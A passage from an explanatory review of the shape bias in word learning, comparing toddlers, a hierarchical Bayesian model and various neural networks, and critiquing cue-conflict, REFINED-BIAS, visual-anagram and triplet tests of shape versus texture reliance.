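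We can work out what such a learner expects after one example. A Dirichlet distribution has the convenient property that its parameters act like counts of examples. Before seeing any dax, the learner behaves as if it had already seen α of them, of which αβ_*v* had the value *v*. It therefore gives the first dax a probability of αβ_*v*/α, or simply β_*v*, of having that value. If the first dax does have it, one real example joins the imaginary ones, and both counts go up by one. The probability that the next dax has the same value is then

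(αβ_*v* + 1) / (α + 1)

and the probability that it has some other value *w* is αβ_*w* / (α + 1).

Suppose there are ten equally common shapes and ten equally common colours, so that every β is 0.1. Let α be 0.1 for shape and 10 for colour.

| Probability that the next dax has | Shape (α = 0.1) | Colour (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| the same value as the first dax | 1.01/1.1 = 0.92 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| one particular other value | 0.01/1.1 = 0.009 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

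Now the learner has to choose between a toy with the dax's shape in a new colour and a toy with the dax's colour in a new shape. If we treat the features as independent, we can multiply their probabilities. A dax would look like the shape match with probability 0.92 × 0.09, or about 0.083, and like the colour match with probability 0.009 × 0.18, or about 0.0017. A dax is therefore about 50 times as likely to look like the shape match. Because all the shapes and colours are equally common, both toys are equally likely to turn up outside the category, so nothing offsets this advantage.

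This example gave the values of α, but the model has to infer them from the categories it has seen. In Smith and colleagues' training, the first wif gives no evidence about α, because its probability is β_*v* whatever α is. The second wif has the same shape as the first, and the probability of that match is 0.92 if α is 0.1 but only 0.18 if α is 10. Four pairs that match in shape therefore favour the smaller α for shape by (0.92/0.18)⁴, or about 650 to 1. The colours never match within a pair. A mismatch is ten times as probable under the larger α (0.82 against 0.08), so four of them favour the larger α for colour by 10,000 to 1. Kemp and colleagues' model starts with a mild expectation that categories are uniform, which pulls its estimates of α for colour towards smaller values, but four pairs are still enough to separate shape from the other features.

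When Kemp and colleagues gave their model a description of the training objects from 2002, it preferred the shape match for both trained and new categories, slightly more strongly for the trained ones. The toddlers had done the same. A version of the model that cannot learn α would fail at this. In the marble example, given ten all-black bags, ten all-white bags and one black marble from a new bag, the full model predicted that 99% of the new bag was black. The version with a fixed α predicted 75%, as it would have without the other 20 bags.

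The model also predicts that, with a fixed number of examples, the best way to teach the shape bias is to give two examples of as many categories as possible. One example per category provides no evidence about α. Many examples of a few categories are wasteful, because after drawing ten black marbles from a bag, nearly any learner would expect the eleventh to be black.

Kemp and colleagues disagree with Smith and colleagues about the order of learning. In Smith's account, children first learn what individual categories are like and then generalize across them. In Kemp's model, the generalization can come first. One simulation used two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. The model's estimates for any particular bag remained uncertain, but it assigned a fairly high probability to bags in general being mixed. Abstract knowledge that appears very early in childhood may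 therefore look innate when the child has learned it quickly from a few examples of each of many categories.

A learner with one α for each feature would apply the shape bias to everything, including non-solids such as cream. Kemp and colleagues therefore extended the model so that it could sort categories into groups, each with its own α and β, and infer the number of groups. After training on two solid and two non-solid categories, with two examples of each, the extended model categorized a new solid thing by shape and a new non-solid one by material.

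The model does not settle the dispute about names. It treats a name only as a sign of which objects belong together, so it predicts that the toddlers who heard no names should have learned just as well, provided they understood that each pair was a category. Those toddlers did not learn as well. The model also starts with a great deal of help, since it receives each object as a list with separate entries for shape, colour and texture, which neither a child's eyes nor a photograph provides.

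### What small neural networks learned

Neural networks let researchers test whether a learner without explicit probabilities can learn the same regularity. The experiments in this part date from 2012 to 2018, and their networks were tiny compared with current ones. Their small size let the researchers control everything the networks learned from.

Schilling, Sims and Colunga (2012), in *Taking Development Seriously*, trained a network on 50 nouns with roughly the mixture of categories in a typical 30-month-old's vocabulary. About half named solid things with a characteristic shape, and the rest included solids grouped by material, such as cheese, and non-solid substances, such as glue. For new solid things, the network chose the shape match 50% of the time before training and 78% of the time after. The preference first appeared after about 15 words. A vocabulary can therefore teach the preference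 even when many of its nouns don't name things by shape, at least if the network receives shape and material as separate inputs. The network also overextended the preference to non-solids in complicated shapes, such as paint smeared into a peace symbol, which it matched by shape 62% of the time after training.

In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) asked how little experience a network needs to learn a preference for shape. They repeated the training from 2002 but varied the number of categories and the number of examples in each. Their first network received each object as 60 ones and zeros, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture. They counted as its choice the object whose internal representation was most similar to that of the object being matched. Before training, the network chose the shape, colour and texture matches about equally often.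 After training on three examples of each of four categories, it chose the shape match for entirely new objects 80% of the time.

They then trained a small convolutional network on pictures of coloured polygons, so that it had to find the shapes for itself.

| Training pictures | Shape choices for new objects |
|---|---|
| 4 categories, 12 examples each | 70% |
| 8 categories, 6 examples each | 75% |
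| 32 categories, 3 examples each | 74% |

Feinman and Lake conclude that neural networks can approach both children and the Bayesian model in how little data they need. The comparison is a bit generous to the networks, because they were trained on each example hundreds of times and received texture in a separate input channel instead of in the visible picture. When the researchers printed the texture on the polygons, even an untrained network preferred shape, which would have spoiled the experiment. But the toddlers had 17 months of other experience to draw on, so it is hard to say who had the advantage.

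Feinman and Lake also trained 20 networks on a mixture of names for shapes, colours and textures. The networks whose preference for shape grew most also learned object names fastest, with a correlation of 0.76. The 2004 study of eight toddlers found a similar correlation of 0.81. As with the toddlers, the preference need not have caused the faster learning, since a network that is good at distinguishing shapes should both develop a stronger preference for shape and learn object names faster.

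Feinman and Lake also trained networks on categories organised by colour. These networks needed only three examples of two categories to reach a colour choice rate of 73%. Colour is much easier to learn than shape because a network can recognise a colour from a single pixel but must combine many pixels to recognise a shape.

### A balanced vocabulary and a preference for colour

The ease of learning colour strongly affected an agent that Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained at DeepMind. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, they put the agent in a simulated room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction, such as "pencil" or "blue". The agent saw the room as a grid of pixels and could move and turn. It received a reward for bumping into the right object and a penalty for bumping into the wrong one.

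Besides ordinary shape and colour words, the agent learned ambiguous words such as "dax", which always referred to an object with one particular shape and colour, for example a black pencil. Black things and pencils appeared nowhere else in its training. In the test, the agent received the word "dax" and had to choose between, say, a blue pencil and a black fork.

Hill and colleagues compared agents with three different vocabularies. The agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words preferred colour, and so did the one that had learned eight of each. Only the agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred shape.

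Hill and colleagues suggest that the balanced agent drifted to colour because colour is directly available in its input, whereas it has to work out shape. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues give a similar explanation for why infants prefer shape to function. In both accounts, the learner relies on the feature that is easier to perceive unless its experience favours another strongly enough. But learners differ in what they can easily perceive. A toddler who has handled cups for a year has a much better sense of their shape than a network that starts from raw pixels, so the same vocabulary could produce different preferences in the two.

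The result also shows why a machine's preference cannot be attributed to its architecture without looking at its training. Agents with the same design came to prefer colour or shape, depending on the words they learned. Hill and colleagues argue that a preference for shape in networks trained on ImageNet is also more likely to come from ImageNet's categories, most of which depend on shape, than from the networks' convolutional design.

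### Why languages have so many shape words

If children learn to generalize by shape because their parents' nouns group things by shape, we still need to explain why the nouns do so. Portelance, Frank and colleagues (2021) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency*. The problem arises whether children are learning beliefs about kinds or learning to attend to shape, because on both accounts they learn from categories that adults already use. They propose that nouns for shape-based categories exist because people often need to tell things apart by shape.

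They tested the idea with pairs of neural networks that had to invent a language. One network, the speaker, received a picture of an object and sent a message made of arbitrary symbols. The other, the listener, received four pictures and used the message to pick out the one showing the same object from a different angle. The objects came in ten shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. In some games, the four objects differed only in shape, so a message about colour was useless. The researchers used the share of such games to measure communicative need, which is how often speakers need to make a particular distinction.

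The networks started with a fixed vision system that mainly encoded local features such as colour, so they had no built-in preference for shape. But as the networks learned to communicate efficiently, their languages became biased towards shape. Portelance and colleagues then had new networks learn from the previous generation's speakers. The bias persisted over the generations only when the new networks both learned from a shape-biased language and played games in which they needed to distinguish shapes.

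This is a problem for a simple version of learned attention, in which children only absorb a pattern in what they hear. It is less of a problem for the theory in general, since children who hear shape words also use them to ask for things. The simulation cannot show how often people need to distinguish objects by shape, because the researchers set that frequency. Measuring it would require recordings of everyday conversation.

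### A test that gave no example

A more recent experiment seems at first to contradict the earlier successes with networks. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The three made-up adjectives stood for a shape, a colour and a texture. In the main version of the text, each of the 32 nouns had one shape word in all its sentences, while the colour and texture words varied. Cacioli used eight versions of the text, three sizes of model and five random starting points, for a total of 120 training runs.

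The models ranked the right shape word above a wrong one 100% of the time for nouns in the text, but only 50% to 52% of the time for new nouns, which is no better than guessing. Larger models and more text did not help. Cacioli concludes that models trained this way memorize examples but don't form an overhypothesis.

The test with new nouns cannot support that conclusion. Each question contained a noun that the model had never seen, say "zull", and two shape words, one of which Cacioli had assigned to zulls. The model had no information about what shape a zull was. Even a child who was certain that all zulls have the same shape would have to guess which shape. In the formula from Kemp and colleagues, the probability of a shape before the first example is β_*v*, whatever the value of α, so two equally common shapes are equally probable and a perfect Bayesian learner would also score 50%.

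Cacioli ran a Bayesian model on the text, and it inferred an α of 0.005 for the main version and 0.78 for a version with the regularity scrambled. This confirms that the text contained an overhypothesis to learn, but not that the test could detect whether a model had learned it.

To supply the missing example, Cacioli ran a second test in which the model read a sentence describing a zull and then completed another sentence about zulls. The right shape word moved up the model's ranking of possible words, from an average position of 5.65 to 4.28. But it moved up almost as far, to 4.33, when the second sentence was about a different new noun. Cacioli takes this to mean that the model had merely become more likely to repeat a word it had just read.

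That may be so, but this result is also hard to interpret because of how the models represented the new nouns. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. The new nouns had never occurred in training, so their lists had never been adjusted and were almost indistinguishable (a cosine similarity of about 0.999). A model will therefore treat a sentence about "zull" much like the same sentence about another new noun, whether or not it has learned that things with the same name share a shape. When Cacioli gave the new nouns the number lists of trained nouns, the models no longer handled them differently from trained nouns.

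Another, more informative test used a version of the text in which some categories had a constant shape and others a constant texture, and the two groups appeared in different sentence patterns. For the texture categories, the models were right 98% to 100% of the time when the usual sentence pattern was present, but only 14% to 24% when they had just the noun, so they were evidently relying more on the sentence pattern than on the noun. Cacioli acknowledges that the text had very few patterns, which may have encouraged this shortcut, and that richer text might lead to a different result.

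A fair test of the overhypothesis would use new nouns that the model can tell apart, for instance nouns that had appeared in training in sentences that did not mention their shape. The model would read one description of a zull and then complete a second description. If it had learned the regularity, it would repeat the shape word far more often than the colour or texture word when the second description was also of a zull, but not when it used a different new noun.

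## Shape against texture when networks classify familiar things

Unlike the small networks that learned made-up nouns, ImageNet classifiers learn from photographs, in which shape and texture nearly always indicate the same category, as when a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People see a cat in this picture, but ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64%.

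### How the cue-conflict test works

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no texture of their own, so the researchers used pictures filled with many objects of the same kind, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

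They then combined the pictures by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. An image network processes both pictures. From the cat photograph, the program takes the responses of the network's filters at each position, which preserve the layout. From the elephant skin, it takes a table of how strongly each pair of filters responds together:

G_*ij* = Σ_*k* F_*ik* F_*jk*

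Here F_*ik* is the response of filter *i* at position *k*. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records which patterns occur together but not where. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout roughly matches the cat's and its table roughly matches the elephant skin's.

The researchers paired each of 16 shape categories with each of 16 texture categories and made five pictures for each of the 256 pairs, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and the texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. The researchers left these 80 out of the score because the shape and texture did not conflict.

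Ten adults saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a flash of visual noise to limit further processing. They had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and said there was no right or wrong answer.

The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the researchers reduced these to the same 16 using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For example, they counted "tabby cat" as "cat". They ignored categories that belonged to none of the 16.

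For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer, "elephant" is a texture answer, and "oven" is neither. If n_*s* is the number of shape answers and n_*t* the number of texture answers, the cue-conflict score is

n_*s* / (n_*s* + n_*t*)

Suppose a network gives 180 shape answers, 620 texture answers and 400 others. Its shape-bias score is 180/800, or 22.5%, because the 400 other answers don't count.

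### How people and networks scored

The adults scored 95.9%. The four networks, all designed between 2012 and 2015, scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues also told another ten adults to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, but a substantial share of their answers still matched the shape.

Children classify these pictures much as adults do. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested 52 children and teenagers from schools in Bern on 240 of the same pictures, mixed with ordinary photographs. The children answered by pointing to icons on a laminated sheet and could take as long as they liked. The researchers told them the pictures looked odd because someone had left them in the sun and some had stuck together.

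| Who or what took the test | Cue-conflict score |
|---|---|
| Children aged 4–6 | 88% |
| Children aged 7–9 | 91% |
| Children aged 10–12 | 94% |
| Teenagers aged 13–15 | 93% |
| Adults | 97% |
| VGG-19, trained on 1.3 million pictures | 8% |
| ResNeXt, trained on 1.3 million pictures | 26% |
| BiT-M, trained on 14 million pictures | 57% |
| SWSL, trained on 940 million pictures | 56% |

The youngest group had 21 children who saw about 60 pictures each, so its score is less certain than the others. The networks trained on more pictures came closer to the children, but a fifth network, trained on 3.6 billion pictures, still gave more texture answers than shape answers.

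### Why this is not the children's test

Huber and colleagues note that "shape bias" has two meanings. Psychologists use the term for what children do with new words, while researchers often use it for what the cue-conflict score measures. In the cue-conflict test, the observer sees one picture and assigns it to a familiar category, whereas the novel noun test introduces a new name and offers a choice of objects.

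An ImageNet classifier has learned from about 1,300 labelled pictures per category before it is tested. The test shows which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict, much as a green apple would show whether a fruit sorter that had only seen red ones relies on colour or shape. It does not show what the network would do with a single example of something new.

Some of the toddlers who recognised a truck from a few grey blocks did not yet extend new names by shape, so even children can have the first ability without the second. We therefore cannot infer from a network's low cue-conflict score how it would extend a new name, or from a high score that it has learned the overhypothesis about names and shape.

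### Problems with the pictures and the score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the cue-conflict score is unreliable even as a measure of how networks classify familiar things. They asked 88 people to identify the shape in some cue-conflict pictures and the texture in others. They used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well people agreed with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

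This casts doubt on the adults' score of 96%. People who can't tell what a texture is will rarely give the texture answer, and the formula leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture. Failing to recognize the texture may also explain why some adults gave shape answers when told to go by texture. Geirhos and colleagues instead took the large number of these answers as a sign that people find shape very hard to ignore. People identified almost all of the original texture pictures correctly, so the textures seem to have become harder to recognize once style transfer had applied them to other objects.

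Style transfer also gives researchers no control over how strong each cue is. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard almost hidden by elephant skin and a bear that is invisible among clocks. If a network answers "clock" to the second picture, that is little evidence that it prefers texture, because the bear can't be seen. The clocks also aren't purely a texture, since each one has the shape of a clock.

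Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raise two further problems in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). Style transfer puts the texture in the background as well as on the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture gets more evidence for the texture category. The human participants had to click on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. The children in Bern used similar icons.

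The formula doesn't measure how well a network recognizes either cue. Kim and colleagues compare a network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% with one that gets them right in 80% and 20%. Both score 80%, although the second is ten times as good at recognizing either cue. A network's score can also rise because it gets worse at recognizing textures, even if it gets no better at recognizing shapes. If its shape answers stay at 30% while its texture answers fall from 50% to 10%, its score doubles from 37.5% to 75%.

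The score also depends on which answers the network may give. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat", because rabbit is not among the 16 categories. The network then gets credit for a cat it did not really recognize. Kim and colleagues tested a range of convolutional networks both ways. With all 1,000 categories available, the networks gave the shape answer for 4% of the pictures and the texture answer for 21%. With only the 16 categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives scores of 16% and 40% for the same networks and pictures.

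Restricting networks to 16 options instead of 1,000 makes the comparison with people fairer, because people also had only 16 icons to choose from. But if three quarters of a network's unrestricted answers match neither the shape nor the texture, the main finding is that the network does not recognize the pictures.

### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate pictures. It uses ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The researchers inspected all 300 pictures in each category. People agreed much more on these pictures, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

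The new score uses the network's ranking of all 1,000 categories. If r_*i* is the rank of the correct category for picture *i*, and there are N pictures, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_*i* 1/r_*i*

A network scores 1 for ranking the correct category first, 1/2 for ranking it second and 1/100 for ranking it hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate this score separately for shape and texture, and report both. They also calculate a preference for shape, which is the shape score divided by the sum of the two scores.

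This changes ResNet-50's preference for texture from 77% on the cue-conflict pictures to 49% on the new ones, which is no preference. Reporting the two sensitivities separately also prevents some misreadings. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several networks with less and less precision, the networks became less accurate, yet their cue-conflict scores rose. The new measure showed that the networks were getting worse at recognizing both shapes and textures.

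However, REFINED-BIAS no longer sets shape against texture. A network that does well on hourglasses and badly on strawberries is scored as preferring shape, although it never had to choose between shape and texture. The result also depends on which categories the researchers picked, and they deliberately picked ones that networks could recognize. The new test better measures how well a network can use each cue, but it cannot show which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted.

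### Three reasons to answer "elephant"

A network might classify the cat with elephant skin as an elephant because it recognizes both the cat's outline and the elephant's skin but gives more weight to the skin. It might also be unable to recognize a cat by its overall form, and so rely on the skin alone. Or it might not separate the cat from the background, in which case most of the picture is elephant skin.

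The phrase "texture bias" covers all three, though they call for different remedies. There is good evidence that the convolutional networks of the 2010s made little use of overall shape. The evidence that they preferred texture is weaker, because the result changes with the test pictures.

#### Preferring texture

If a network relies mainly on texture, removing texture should reduce its performance most. Burgert and colleagues tested this with ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories, weakening one cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A grid of nine large squares breaks up the overall form, and a grid of 36 small ones also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the photographs grey.

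Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
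| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling small squares of an image lowered the performance of ResNet-50 with basic training far more than smoothing the image's texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training reduced ResNet-50's reliance on local shape. The vision transformer did about as well as the retrained ResNet-50, and CLIP came closest to people.

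The columns are not quite comparable, because the alterations differ in strength. The researchers found that smoothing left about half of the fine surface detail, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A stronger smoothing filter might have lowered accuracy more. Comparing people and networks within a column is safer, because they saw the same photographs. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by 20%. So this network depended on texture more than people do, though it depended even more on local shape.

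An earlier experiment also found no strong preference for texture. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of something else, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and left the background plain. VGG-19 gave the texture category a higher probability than the shape category for 23 of the pictures. It favoured shape for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals. Its first choice was the correct shape for five pictures and the correct texture for four. For the other 31 it was neither, as when it classified an aeroplane with the fur of an otter as a hatchet.

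The cues a network relies on also depend on the images it has to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of natural photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images, then weakened the cues as before. With natural photographs, disrupting shape reduced performance most. The medical networks depended more on colour, which helps to distinguish tissues and skin lesions, though not chest X-rays, which are grey. The networks for satellite images depended most on texture. This is sensible, because a field or a residential area has no characteristic outline, and a person sorting such images would also look at the surface pattern.

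#### Using overall form

People kept 97% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into nine large squares and shuffled them. The pieces of an ordinary photograph evidently contain enough clues for even people to classify it without the overall form. Researchers therefore have to make the pieces uninformative to test whether a network can use overall form.

Baker and colleagues showed VGG-19 photographs of 20 glass figurines, and its first choice was never right. It classified a goose as a web site and an otter as an oxygen mask. Its first choice was also wrong for all 40 outline drawings. It did much better with black silhouettes, where the correct category was among its top five choices for 20 out of 40. The silhouette result showed that the network could make some use of shape.

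VGG-19's mistakes suggested that it relied on local features of shape, such as straight edges. It classified a bear silhouette made mostly of straight lines as a warplane, a stretcher or a couch, which also have straight edges. To test this explanation, Baker and colleagues altered six silhouettes that the network had recognized, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which ruined the overall form but kept most of the local edges. In the other, they kept the overall form but made the outline jagged, like the edge of a saw.

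| Altered silhouettes | People, after one second | VGG-19, correct category in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Jagged outline | 92% | 0 of 6 |

People had little trouble naming silhouettes with jagged outlines, but VGG-19 failed on every one and classified several as curly-haired dogs. When the parts were rearranged instead, people did poorly and the network missed only a shirt, for which it suggested "sweatshirt". The test used only six silhouettes and ten people per version, and people had to write down a name while the network had five guesses. People may also have been reluctant to call rearranged camel parts a camel. However, none of this explains the network's failure on the jagged silhouettes. Its training photographs probably contained few objects with jagged outlines like these, but people have not seen many either.

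*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter test. The researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. Only the arrangement distinguishes the two pictures. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognizes both animals. There are nine possible animals, so a network that guesses will succeed on about one pair in 81.

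The researchers tested 86 networks on 72 pairs. ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs got 17, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on captioned pictures, got 56. The two transformers were 76% and 75% accurate on ImageNet, so neither accuracy nor basic architecture explains the difference. The highest-scoring networks came close to people. The inability to use overall form was therefore limited to particular networks, and some more recent ones have largely overcome it.

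Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2, one of the better networks, does this. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learned from pictures without labels, and it got 44 pairs right. Its score collapsed when they restricted each patch in one of its middle layers to information from patches at most two steps away, but barely changed when they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones. The network evidently recognizes the animals by relating distant parts of the picture. BagNets, convolutional networks that can use only small regions, got at most four pairs right, even though the best of them reached 61% accuracy on ImageNet.

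The anagram score and the cue-conflict score are correlated (0.64 across the 86 networks), but one is a poor substitute for the other. Several training methods that greatly raise the cue-conflict score, including training on repainted photographs, had little or no effect on the anagram score. This would be expected if those methods mainly teach networks to ignore texture. Kim and colleagues found another reason to doubt that "shape" in the cue-conflict test means overall form. The categories that networks could recognize by shape in the cue-conflict pictures tended to be the ones they could recognize from edge drawings, but not from silhouettes.

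#### Separating an object from its background

When people look at a closed outline, they see an object that fills the space inside it. Baker and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks don't do this and treat the edge of an object like any other line. VGG-19 classified some outline drawings as a hook, a safety pin or a syringe, as if the black line itself were the object. It recognized 20 of the researchers' 40 silhouettes, but only three when they were reduced to outlines. But outline drawings are very unlike photographs, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the drop.

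In the cue-conflict test, a network that doesn't separate the object from its surroundings will treat the elephant skin behind the cat as evidence for an elephant. Doshi and colleagues found that scores rose substantially when the textured background was removed, so the background explains part of the apparent preference for texture. But the cue-conflict score only weakly predicts how a network handles backgrounds in general. In a separate test of whether networks classify photographs by the object or the background, the cue-conflict score had a correlation of 0.32 with the results, while the anagram score had a correlation of 0.76.

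## Giving networks the same test as children

Because the cue-conflict test uses familiar objects, some researchers have given networks a version of the novel noun test, showing them an unfamiliar object and having them choose between one that matches it in shape and one that matches it in some other way, as children do. But using the same pictures does not guarantee a fair test, because children and networks take in pictures and give answers in very different ways.

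*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a learner knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). Babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they know something about falling, so they may drop their toys only because their hands are clumsy. The paper calls a comparison species-fair if neither learner fails because of a limit unrelated to the ability being tested.

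Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer. One is to give machines human limits, for example by filtering a network's input through a model of the human retina. Another is to give people the limits of machines. Networks classify certain patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle, which seems absurd, but people who have to choose from the network's own list of labels pick the same label more often than chance would predict. The third is to adapt the task to each learner, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and children with stickers.

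Some differences between people and networks remain even when the test is fair. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine convolutional networks did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing after a million.

Firestone counts the shape bias among the differences that can disappear, because networks go by shape after training on pictures in which texture is useless. But that training changes the network, so the result shows that a network of this design can learn to go by shape, but not that the original network already could.

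### One new name, with colour as the rival

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues gave an early version of the children's test to networks at DeepMind. Linda Smith supplied photographs of objects from her experiments with children. The objects formed ten sets, each with a main object, a shape match and a colour match, photographed on five backgrounds. The researchers added 30 sets from the web. In one of these, the main object was a silver tuning fork, the shape match a black tuning fork and the colour match a silver guitar capo.

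The researchers first tested Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The shape match and the colour match each received a new label, and the main object took the label of whichever match was closer in the network's internal representation. The second model, a Matching Network, started from Inception's representations and trained on many small tasks in which it had to label a picture after seeing one labelled example of each category. The researchers kept reassigning the labels, so it could not memorise which label went with which category.

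| Model | Shape choices, laboratory objects | Shape choices, objects from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 68% | 97% |
| Matching Network | 70% | 100% |

The web pictures were probably easier. They all had a white background, and a black tuning fork and a silver one have the same parts and are the same kind of thing, as well as having the same outline.

Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. All 15 classified ImageNet pictures almost equally well, but their preference for shape varied. On the laboratory objects, they chose the shape match 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of such networks would score between 58% and 68%. Each network's preference also fluctuated during training and was not reliably related to its accuracy.

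Ritter and colleagues call this variation large, but on a test of 50 trials, 4.9 points is only two or three trials. The result still illustrates the problem with the fruit sorter, because networks that learned from the same pictures and scored the same on the usual test gave different answers about new objects.

### Why colour is a weak rival

These scores need not conflict with the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues reported a year later. Ritter's networks never had to choose between shape and texture, and ImageNet gives a network much less reason to rely on colour than on texture. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised their test objects about equally well in grey and in colour. They also tested a network that had to rely on fine surface detail, because it could use only patches nine pixels wide, too small to show the shape of most objects. It still had the right category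 among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Colour competes much more strongly with shape in a network that has not trained on ImageNet. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures from ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. They trained networks on tasks in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. The networks came to represent colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. Before training, colour was already the easiest of the three to read from the networks, and texture the hardest.

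In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) swapped the colours in photographs to produce images such as blue strawberries. Networks trained from scratch on small collections lost a lot of accuracy on these pictures, while networks first trained on ImageNet lost less. Training on ImageNet had therefore probably already weakened the networks' reliance on colour before Ritter and colleagues tested whether they favoured shape over colour.

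A convolutional design does not by itself make a network prefer shape over colour. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes tests on negative images, which keep an object's shape but reverse its brightness. A network trained on ordinary images correctly classified 80% of ordinary images but only 39% of negatives. A network trained on both correctly classified 78% of each.

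### The triplet test

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested whether networks match objects by shape or by texture. Each trial used a triplet of pictures: a main object, a shape match with a different texture, and a texture match with a different shape. The researchers compared the network's internal representations of the pictures by cosine similarity. The triplet score is the share of trials in which the main object is more similar to the shape match than to the texture match.

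The triplet score counts every trial, whereas the cue-conflict score leaves some out. It also needs no category names, so researchers can use it with invented objects and with networks that have no list of categories.

Tartaglini and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, and CLIP, which learned from captions. They also tested two networks trained without labels. One was a ResNet-50 trained with a method called DINO, and the other learned from video recorded by a camera on a young child's head. For comparison, they tested ten untrained ResNet-50s and ten untrained vision transformers, all with random weights.

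#### Removing the background

The first experiment used the cue-conflict pictures, in which the texture covers the background as well as the object. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose the shape match in 2% of trials, an even stronger preference for texture than its cue-conflict score suggests.

The researchers then gradually faded the background to white, leaving the texture only on the object, and every network chose shape more often. With a completely white background, the vision transformers and the head-camera network chose shape 70% to 80% of the time, DINO chose it nearly always, and the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it only slightly more than half the time. Repeating the experiment with the original classification method gave a very similar pattern for the networks that had learned from labels. The background therefore seems to matter more than whether researchers look at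 a network's answers or its representations.

#### Changing size and position

In these pictures, the main object and its shape match covered exactly the same part of the image, so a network could have matched them by their overlapping pixels. In the second experiment, the researchers shrank the objects to as little as a fifth of their original size and, in half the conditions, placed them in random positions.

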